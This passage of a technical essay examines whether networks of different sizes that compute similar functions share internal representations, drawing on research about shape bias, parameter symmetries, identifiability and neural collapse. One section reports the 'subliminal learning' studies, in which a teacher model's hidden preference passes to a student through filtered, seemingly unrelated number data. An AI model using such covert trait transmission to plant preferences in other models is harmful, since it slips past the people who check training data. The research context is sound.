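These criticisms make the exact percentages hard to interpret, and "texture bias" may be the wrong name for what Geirhos and colleagues found. But step 2 still fails, because networks with the same architecture can come to depend on different cues. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finely shuffled pictures, more than twice as much as the standard version did.

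### Whether size changes the cue

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that a network with 22 billion weights had a shape share of 87% on the original test, the highest for any vision network at the time. Most networks scored between 20% and 30%, and people scored 96%. These scores could mean that large networks recognize dogs by their outlines and small ones by their fur.

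But the large network had also trained on 4 billion images, about 3,000 times as many as ImageNet contains. Among the four networks in the 2018 study, which all trained on the same photographs, shape share did not rise with size. VGG-16, the largest with about 138 million weights, had the lowest shape share. AlexNet, with about 60 million, had the highest, and GoogLeNet, with about 7 million, came in between.

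Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, studied networks that learn to match images with captions. When two networks trained on the same 80 million examples, the larger had a lower shape share than the smaller (0.54 compared with 0.63). Patch size could account for the whole difference, because the larger network divides each image into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32. Two other networks, equal in size but with patches of 32 and 16 pixels, scored 0.575 and 0.473. When networks with the same patch size and image resolution were compared after further training on ImageNet, the larger scored slightly higher (0.51 compared with 0.47).

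*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no apparent correlation between the size of the language component and shape bias in systems that answer questions about images. On their cleaner test, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all the large-scale pretrained networks they examined, including the smallest.

The most extensive recent evidence on other misleading cues comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which evaluated 194 networks that learn from images and captions. One test uses pictures of city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. A network's score is its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handles worst. One network with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4%, while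 another with 83.0% scored 31.2%.

To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared networks of the same family with the same training data, image resolution and patch size. The larger network scored higher on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On the car test it scored an average of 4.2 points lower, but the results were split between 12 improvements and 13 declines. In one family, scores went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the networks grew. Because the results varied so much, the average decline is weak evidence that size hurts performance on the car test, but larger networks showed no reliable benefit either.

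Across all 194 networks, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For the amount of training data, the correlations with accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger networks therefore seem better at using whatever cues are available, including misleading ones, while more data also helps when the cues conflict.

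### Copying a teacher's answers on unrelated data

Another way to test step 2 is to train one network directly on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the trait, then trained a "student" on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to name the teacher's. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. The paper also notes that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the love of owls or only the concept of an owl. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses a typical version of the procedure, training on 10,000 examples and testing the preference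 with 50 questions.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. Let J be a table showing how much each output on the number sequences changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. To compare this movement with the teacher's change, multiply the two weight by weight and add up the products:

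Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training inputs are about. If Δ, the teacher's change in weights, includes whatever makes the teacher favour owls, the student may pick up some of that preference too. The argument doesn't apply when the student starts from different weights, because Δ is a change to the teacher's starting weights.

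Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference even if the two started from different weights, but that the effect is much larger when they started from the same ones. They used Pythia language models with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and among those the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different random starts and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which cannot share starting weights, they were 18% and 1.9 points.

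All these students learned from a teacher's answers on the same narrow kind of data, yet their answers about animals differed greatly. How far a student's agreement with its teacher extended beyond that data depended largely on what the two already had in common. A small and a large dog network share no starting weights, so their agreement on one set of photographs is weak evidence that they will agree on others.

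The evidence is limited because nobody required the students to reproduce the teacher's numbers exactly, and because the numbers contained some information about the trait. When Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, students of the Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect.

Students also pick up more from richer outputs. In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included Pythia models of several sizes. This matters for Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal to distil large models into small stand-ins, because distillation can use such probabilities. But these include probabilities for animal names, and when Tang and colleagues removed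 those names from the training signal in a related test, almost nothing passed from the model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million.

### Whether broader data would close the gap

An obvious reply is that real training sets are far more varied than the one with the furry dogs. Four billion images surely include some of hairless dogs and shaggy rugs, and each such image rules out every function that misclassifies it.

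There is good evidence that training on more data helps. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images and found that larger training sets improved accuracy more than advanced architectures did. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) examined more than 1,000 models and found that those with larger training sets were better at joining fragments of an outline into an object, an ability it links to shape bias. In the experiment on seeds, two BiT networks disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet pictures, while the ResNets disagreed on 16% and 51%.

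The BiT comparison probably overstates the benefit of the larger dataset. All 30 BiT networks shared the same initial training on 300 million images and differed only in the final stage, while each ResNet was trained from scratch. Even so, the BiT networks' accuracies on pictures with altered contrast varied more than the ResNets' did. Success on unusual images is also harder to interpret when the training set is huge. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, a network may have seen similar images in training, in which case the test no longer shows how it behaves on unfamiliar ones.

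The amount of data may matter less than whether it separates the cues. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based recognition in networks trained on at most 1.5 million images, presented in a way that imitates human visual development. In Sarridis and colleagues' car test, networks trained on 13 million unfiltered images with captions averaged 21%. The average rose to 41% with 128 million images and 62% with 1 billion, but was 61% with 12.8 billion. These groups also differed in network size and design, so the plateau may have other causes.

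Filtering gave mixed results too. Sarridis and colleagues highlight a curated dataset of about 2 billion images. Networks trained on it averaged 79%, compared with 54% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But networks trained on 1 billion images averaged 62% whether or not the images were filtered.

No amount of data can make step 2 literally true. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no training set could cover all their possible combinations. A weaker version of the step, limited to photographs that someone might plausibly take, is more reasonable. Training on broader data brings networks closer to meeting it, but even the BiT networks, with their shared history, disagreed on a quarter of the images in ObjectNet.

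Networks can also agree more than training on the same data guarantees. On sketches, Geirhos and colleagues found that most of their networks tended to misclassify the same images despite differences in architecture and training method, although networks of different width and depth do differ somewhat in their errors. They suggest that networks with similar training data find the same shortcuts. In support, they report that two networks with the same architecture but very different training data made less similar errors than two networks with different architectures and the same data. A small and a large dog detector might therefore both mistake the shaggy rug for a dog, because fur was the easiest cue for both to learn.

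## One function, many possible hidden layers

Suppose step 2 holds, and two dog networks give the same output for every possible image. Step 3, that they also have the same representation, does not follow, because many changes to a network's weights alter its hidden activations without altering any output. It is less obvious how different the hidden layers can become, and whether ordinary training produces such differences.

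### Changes that leave every output the same

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves every output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds. The simplest is swapping neurons within a layer. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, but they differ only trivially.

Rescaling matters more. If a researcher multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation grows tenfold. Dividing the outgoing weights by 10 then gives the next layer the same input as before. If the neuron detects floppy ears, the rescaling stretches the hidden layer along one axis, like the stretched square earlier, without giving ears more influence on the answer.

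Two other symmetries change the number of neurons. One duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy, so together they contribute what the original did alone. The other adds a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its incoming weights can be anything, so it might respond to snouts or to the colour of the sky, but its activation has no effect on the output.

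A larger network can compute exactly the same function as a small dog detector. To widen a layer from 50 neurons to 5,000 without changing the network's output, one can replace each neuron with 100 copies and divide the outgoing weights by 100, or add 4,950 neurons with zero outgoing weights. Copying keeps CKA with the original layer at 1, but adding unused neurons can push it far below 1. To add depth, one can insert a ReLU layer that copies the activations of the previous ReLU layer.

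Language models have further symmetries in attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Attention compares "query" and "key" vectors by their inner products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose changes the vectors but preserves their inner products.

ReLU networks have symmetries other than swaps and rescalings. For example, a neuron whose only incoming weight is 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no swap or rescaling turns one version into the other. For some networks, though, theorems rule out all but a short list of symmetries.

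### Three networks with the same dog score

A very small example shows how much a hidden layer can vary. Let x₁ measure how clearly a photograph shows floppy ears and x₂ how clearly it shows a snout, and let the dog score be x₁ + x₂. Three networks without activation functions compute this score:

- Network A has one hidden unit, x₁ + x₂, and outputs its value.
- Network B has two hidden units, x₁ and x₂, and adds them.
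- Network C has the hidden units x₁ + x₂ and 5(x₁ − x₂). It outputs the first and gives the second an outgoing weight of zero.

All three networks give the same output for every input. For example, a photograph that shows a dog's ears but not its snout has the input (1, 0), and one that shows the snout but not the ears has the input (0, 1). All three networks give both photographs a score of 1.

| Network | Activations for (1, 0) | Activations for (0, 1) | Inner product | Sum of squared weights |
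|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| C | (1, 5) | (1, −5) | −24 | 53 |

The two photographs have identical representations in A's hidden layer, unrelated ones in B's and nearly opposite ones in C's, where the cosine of the angle between them is −24/26, or about −0.92. Replacing the 5 in C with another number c gives an inner product of 1 − c², which has no lower limit.

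Whether the three networks have the same representation depends on how they are compared. An invertible linear map turns B's hidden layer into C's, so linear regression can predict each perfectly from the other. Linear regression can also predict A's hidden layer from B's or C's, but it can't predict theirs from A's, because the sum x₁ + x₂ doesn't determine x₁ and x₂ individually.

Stitching doesn't distinguish the three hidden layers, because the score is a weighted sum of each layer's activations and a linear map can pass that score to the output weights of any other network. The same argument applies to the last hidden layer of any two dog detectors that compute the same function and produce their single output as a weighted sum. At that layer, step 3 is therefore true if "same" means interchangeable in use, but false by the stricter standards.

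Minimizing the sum of squared weights would remove the ambiguity. Suppose A's hidden unit is a(x₁ + x₂) and its outgoing weight is 1/a. The sum is then 2a² + 1/a², and its minimum is 2√2, or about 2.83, where the two terms are equal. No network of this type can compute the score with a smaller sum, however wide it is. Every network that reaches this minimum has the same inner product between the two photographs, about 0.71. A wide network can reach the minimum by splitting the hidden unit into copies, but adding active units that it doesn't use or keeping ears and snouts apart makes the sum larger. If training always found the smallest sum, the function would determine all the inner products.

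### The solution set of two-layer linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ contains the incoming weights of the hidden layer and W₂ the outgoing ones. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. The hidden activations change from H to QH, so the similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs, changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. Rotations and reflections leave this matrix unchanged, but other choices of Q generally don't. Network C is network B after such a change.

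A hidden layer can also respond to properties that don't matter for the task, as long as the outgoing weights block or cancel those responses. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training error, including settings where this happens. The formulas apply only when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. The researchers distinguished four classes among these solutions.

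| Class | What the weights minimize besides training error | Unique similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole input-output map | No |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the activations on the training inputs X and of the outgoing weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all the weights | Yes |

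A unique similarity matrix does not determine the individual neurons, because rotating the hidden activations changes the neurons but not the matrix. The two kinds of minimum also generally have different similarity matrices, so two networks with the same function could both be minimal, in different senses, and still have different representations.

Braun and colleagues then asked whether any practical advantage would favour the classes with a unique matrix. Low test error doesn't, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, not on W₁ and W₂ individually. Robustness to input noise doesn't either. The expected error from such noise is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², so the most robust solutions are the least-squares ones, whose hidden layers can still vary almost arbitrarily.

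Noise in the weights is different because it affects the hidden layer directly. An error in an outgoing weight changes the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and an error in an incoming weight changes the output in proportion to the outgoing weight that follows it. The most robust network therefore has small activations and small outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled noise, only the solutions with minimum representation norm have the lowest expected error.

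Suppose every weight in the dog networks receives independent noise with a small variance σ². For the photograph (1, 0), the expected squared error in the score is about 2σ² for A, 3σ² for B and 27σ² for C. C's error is so large because the noise gives its unused unit a small influence on the output. If the noise is in x₁ and x₂ instead, the error is 2σ² for all three networks.

These classes also affect comparisons between networks. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, the fit depended mainly on which class each network belonged to, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

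### A digit classifier that draws elephants

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom by experiment in networks with ReLU, for which no comparable description of the full solution set exists. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to classify handwritten digits. The hidden layer's activations for 1,024 training images form a square table of numbers that can be displayed as a picture. They then adjusted the weights until the picture showed two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same.

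The elephant network may compute a different function from the original, which weakens the demonstration. Only the predicted classes had to stay the same, so the exact outputs could change, as could the answers for new images. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only exact symmetries. Braun and colleagues could still replace the network's similarity matrix, which originally reflected the task, with one that depended on arbitrary choices of weights.

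They also tested how networks expanded in this way respond to noise. When noise was added to the weights, error grew faster in the networks with rescaled, duplicated or unused neurons than in the originals. Duplicated neurons did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that this freedom grows with width. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a fixed function, they calculated how strongly the similarity matrix could correlate with a reference matrix, such as one from another network or from brain recordings. Each additional neuron widens the range of possible correlations, up to a limit that is the same for every function.

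For high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, the range usually extends from almost −1 to almost 1 if there are no more photographs than pixel values in each photograph. One version of a dog detector then arranges the photographs almost exactly as a chosen reference does, while another arranges them in almost the opposite way. For P photographs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 photographs. A large dog network therefore has more ways to differ from a given representation than a small one with the same function.

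Keeping the weights small can also remove this freedom. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, all the versions of a network with the lowest weight norm share one similarity matrix, which is the same at every width. In this matrix, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Their theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and the symmetries listed in the paper, so deeper networks may have further freedom.

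### Fractured and unified representations

The examples of elephants and unused neurons are artificial, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that two real search processes had produced. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 candidates in each generation. A small network generates each picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every position. Each hidden neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, which makes the entire network easy to inspect.

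Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that generates a picture of a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network of the same design from random weights to reproduce the skull, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden layers differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

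The difference also appears when researchers change one weight at a time. Some weights in the Picbreeder network open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes to the trained network's weights distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, such as the two matching halves of the skull, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

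These networks mix unusual activation functions, such as sines and bell curves, within a layer, but the disorder can occur without them. It also appeared when Kumar and colleagues trained networks that used only ReLU.

A more serious objection is that Kumar and colleagues may have looked at the wrong directions. If features are directions rather than individual neurons, an orderly representation could look like a patchwork when viewed one neuron at a time. They therefore redrew the trained network's layers along the directions in which activations varied most. The redrawn layers were slightly more orderly but still far from those of the Picbreeder network. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour any particular rotation of a layer, and the trained network's picture still broke up. This makes a hidden order unlikely, though they acknowledge not examining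 every possible rotation.

The wiring might also be responsible. Picbreeder networks grow one connection at a time and have relatively few. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept a Picbreeder network's special wiring, randomized the other weights and retrained them with a form of gradient descent. Some symmetric hidden features appeared. In another experiment, they reduced a trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer. They again found more orderly features.

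Do and colleagues measured order as the share of weights they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognizable to an AI judge. Their best pruned networks scored 0.18 for the skull, 0.28 for the butterfly and 0.24 for the apple, compared with 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 for the Picbreeder originals. Networks cut to the same size by other methods scored 0. Gradient descent can therefore find partly orderly solutions, but whether it does depends on which connections are available and on the number of layers. Do and colleagues point out that the evidence for orderly networks comes from a few artificial pictures that people selected.

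Differences in hidden layers can matter even when the outputs are the same, because they can affect how well a network preserves a function during further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function |x|. They built networks by hand in which the two sides of the function share a slope, and compared them with networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. They then trained both kinds on positive x only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, repeatedly. On negative x, which this training didn't cover, the hand-built networks preserved the original function better. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on pictures.

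So two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after identical further training. A large enough jump in slope disrupted the hand-built networks as well, so their advantage has limits. Lehman and Stanley also don't expect any set of data to have a single ideal representation. For instance, between −1 and 1, |x| can be described equally well as part of a repeating triangle wave, and a network organized around that wave would be just as orderly.

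### The solutions that training finds

The main reply is that training may not find these solutions, even though they are possible. In practice, nobody trains a dog detector to draw elephants, and people rarely breed networks by hand. Braun and colleagues say that their analysis ignores how a network would arrive at a given solution. Small and large networks trained by the same procedure might still learn similar representations.

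For linear networks with one hidden layer, a short calculation supports this reply. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. If the steps are very small, W₁ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀG and W₂ at the rate −GW₁ᵀ. It follows that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change at exactly the same rate, so the difference between them never changes:

D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant

Zhao and colleagues discuss conserved quantities of this kind and their connection to symmetries. If all the weights start close to zero, D starts close to zero and stays there. A linear network with D = 0 has the minimum weight norm for its function, and therefore the unique similarity matrix.

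This rules out all three dog networks as end points of training from tiny weights. Each diagonal entry of D is the sum of a hidden unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For A, the entry is 2 − 1 = 1. B's diagonal entries are zero, but the entry for its pair of units is −1. For C's unused unit, the entry is 50 − 0 = 50, so training could end at C only if that unit started with large incoming weights. Training from tiny weights would instead end near the version of A with a sum of 2.83, or at a wider equivalent with the same inner products, so a small and a large network would learn matching representations under these conditions.

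However, these conditions are hard to meet. Gradient descent doesn't minimise the weights by itself. A, B and C all have zero error, so training that started at any of them would stay there. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually eliminate C's unused unit. But practical networks have many layers and activation functions, and they often start from weights that aren't tiny, so the calculation doesn't show that they reach the minimum.

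Small weights also determine the representation only for a given function, and the training data may not determine which function a network learns. Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with networks that learn "exclusive or", which should output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting points produced six networks with two ReLU neurons each. All six are right on the four training cases, but they compute different functions and fall into two families. The similarity matrices of networks from different families are almost uncorrelated. Using the smallest weights would leave only one possible matrix for each function, but it would not make the two families alike.

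The Picbreeder comparison is weaker evidence against the reply because it compares gradient descent with a completely different search process. Two networks trained by gradient descent could be equally fractured and still closely resemble each other. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) compared networks that were all trained by gradient descent. They added a second network that learned to compress the first network's hidden activations, and penalized the first when its activations were hard to compress. Networks trained with and without the penalty drew nearly identical butterflies, but those trained with it had noticeably more regular hidden features.

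The claim that training finds similar solutions is therefore about a particular training recipe, including the starting weights and any penalties. If a lab changes the recipe when it moves from a small dog detector to a large one, the hidden layers may differ for reasons unrelated to size. Even when the recipe stays the same, training doesn't always remove redundancy. Researchers have found near-duplicate neurons in wide networks trained in the ordinary way.

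## When outputs do determine the representation

The three small dog networks could differ inside because a single dog score doesn't determine both the ear value and the snout value. A network that outputs probabilities for many labels produces many more numbers for each photograph. Under some conditions, those numbers determine the last hidden layer almost completely.

### Equal probabilities and the last hidden layer

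Identifiability is the property that outputs determine the representation, up to a stated class of transformations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved it for networks that score each possible answer by an inner product of two learned vectors. One vector, f(x), contains the last hidden layer's activations for the input x. The other, g(y), contains the weights that connect this layer to the output for label y. The network converts the scores into probabilities:

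p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all labels y′. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

Dividing the probability of one label by that of a reference label y₀ cancels the sum. Taking the logarithm then gives

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both networks, so the right sides must be equal too. If the last hidden layer has M neurons, pick M labels other than y₀ and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L. Do the same in the second network to get L′. Together, the M equations become

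Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same invertible linear map turns the second network's last hidden layer into the first network's for every photograph.

The last step requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This is possible only with at least M + 1 labels. With two neurons, the labels "husky", "poodle" and "cat" give two equations for two unknown activations. The labels "dog" and "not a dog" give only one equation, so the theorem covers a dog detector with these labels only if its last hidden layer has a single neuron. Language models usually have more than enough labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but a representation with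 dimensions only in the thousands.

The theorem places no restriction on the layers before the last hidden layer, so it covers a small and a very large network if their last hidden layers have the same width. It also doesn't depend on step 2 of the inference, because the equations hold separately for each photograph on which the probabilities agree. The probabilities must be the same, so two networks that both answer "husky", one with 90% confidence and the other with 99%, don't meet the requirement. Even when the theorem applies, CKA and neighbour overlap can still be low, because the map can stretch some directions more than others.

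### Last layers of different widths

No invertible linear map connects a layer of 50 neurons to a layer of 5,000, so the standard theorem compares only layers of equal width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by comparing only the part of f(x) that affects the probabilities. Any component at right angles to all the differences g(y) − g(y₀) has no effect, because it adds nothing to the inner products. Two networks give the same probabilities exactly when their effective parts have the same number of dimensions and suitable invertible linear maps connect both these parts and the corresponding parts of the label vectors. The rest of the layer can differ between the networks in any way, including nonlinearly.

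In networks B and C from the earlier example, only the direction x₁ + x₂ affects the dog score, so their effective part has one dimension, like A's. For a realistic comparison, suppose a small classifier has 50 neurons in its last hidden layer, a large one has 5,000, and they give the same probabilities for 40 labels. The labels provide at most 39 independent equations. This leaves at least 11 dimensions of the small layer and 4,961 of the large one unconstrained, and they could contain any information or none.

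Models with the same outputs do share some properties of the effective part. Suppose a weighted sum of one language model's activations predicts whether the model would answer "yes" when asked if a text is in English. Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the same is true of every model with the same next-token probabilities, whatever its width. They acknowledge that exact equality is an idealization. Models of this kind give every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no such model can match the data perfectly.

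### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained networks have slightly different probabilities at best, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a slight difference can be enough to break the result. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

Σ p(y|x) × log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

In a small version of their construction, a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer places huskies at (1, 0), poodles at (0, 1), beagles at (−1, 0) and cats at (0, −1). Each label's vector g points towards its own group and has length ρ. A second network is the same except that poodles and beagles, along with their label vectors, have switched places. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because huskies and beagles are opposite each other only in the first network. The best linear map gives an R² of 0.5.

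For a photograph of a husky, both networks give "husky" the same high probability. They differ only on the unlikely labels, since the first considers a poodle more likely than a beagle and the second the reverse. As ρ grows, these probabilities shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence:

| Length ρ of the label vectors | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Best linear fit (R²) |
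|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never exceeded 0.001.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the proof uses the log ratios for all labels, however improbable, while KL divergence weights each disagreement by the label's probability. The usual training loss also gives little weight to disagreements about improbable labels, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. Two classifiers can therefore both be arbitrarily close to a perfect loss without having linearly related representations.

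Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they repeatedly trained a ResNet with two neurons in its last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes. In one run, the trucks ended up between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the runs was fairly large, at about 1.1. Fitting 10 classes into two dimensions also forces the network to put only some classes next to each other, which a wider layer might avoid.

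Closeness does carry over under a stricter distance between distributions. For each label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), and let s′(y) be the same quantity for the second network. The main ingredient of Nielsen and colleagues' distance is the standard deviation across inputs of

log p(y|x) / s(y) − log p′(y|x) / s′(y)

for whichever label makes it largest. Similar terms cover the reference label and the label vectors. Improbable labels count fully here, because nothing multiplies the logarithms by a probability. If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For a layer of 50 neurons, this guarantees something only if ε is below 0.01. For the two-neuron CIFAR-10 networks the threshold is 0.25, and the two runs were about 1.55 apart.

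*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance. Its square, d², is the average squared difference between the networks' logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y). When the logits are centred on zero, the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where M is the number of directions in which the logits vary and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ², so it grows as the KL divergence approaches zero.

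If every label has probability at least τ, a small KL divergence does limit d², but only to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. That factor is about 760 million when τ is one in a million.

When one network learns from another's outputs, the choice of distance between those outputs affects how similar their representations become. In one experiment, ResNets learned to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a teacher ResNet of a different size. Students trained to minimise KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teacher, compared with about 0.76 for students trained to match its logits. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 48% and 49%. On a set of bird pictures, attributes such as crest colour could be read linearly from the teacher's last hidden layer, but almost not at all from those of the KL students. The small stand-ins that Upadhyay and colleagues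 propose might therefore resemble the original models more closely if laboratories matched logits instead of minimising KL divergence, although a correlation of 0.76 is still far from a perfect match.

In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues also tested the effect of width. They trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. The last hidden layer always had two neurons. Among networks with over 90% accuracy, the wider ones had closer output distributions and more similar representations, and the distances between them also varied less. This supports the idea that larger networks are more alike, but only on an artificial task. Because the wide networks were compared with each other, the result doesn't show that a wide network resembles a narrow one.

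### Neural collapse

Training itself can also make last hidden layers alike. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

- The activations for all training images of a class converge on a single point, the class mean.
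- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- Each label's weights come to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

For two classes, the cosine is −1, so the means point in opposite directions. For three it is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, and for 1,000 it is about −0.001, almost a right angle.

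Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks and found this pattern across seven datasets and three architectures. Their networks for CIFAR-100 included a 13-layer VGG and a 250-layer DenseNet, though they didn't set out to compare sizes. If both collapse completely, their last hidden layers have a CKA of 1 on the training images, whatever their widths. They trained all the networks with weight decay, so pressure towards small weights may partly explain the pattern.

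Collapse also means that switching the poodles and beagles no longer matters, because a rotation or reflection can undo any exchange of places when all classes are equally far apart. But C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions to be equally far apart, so this arrangement is impossible for four classes in a plane, or for 50,000 tokens in a language model with a few thousand dimensions.

A fully collapsed layer retains nothing about a training photograph except its label, so two such layers match for much the same reason that their outputs do. If the only labels are "dog" and "not a dog", complete collapse puts every training dog at one point and every other training image at the opposite point. A small and a large detector would match perfectly, but neither layer could distinguish a husky from a poodle. Separate labels for each breed would keep the breeds apart but lose the resemblance between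 them, because a husky would be as far from a malamute as from a teapot.

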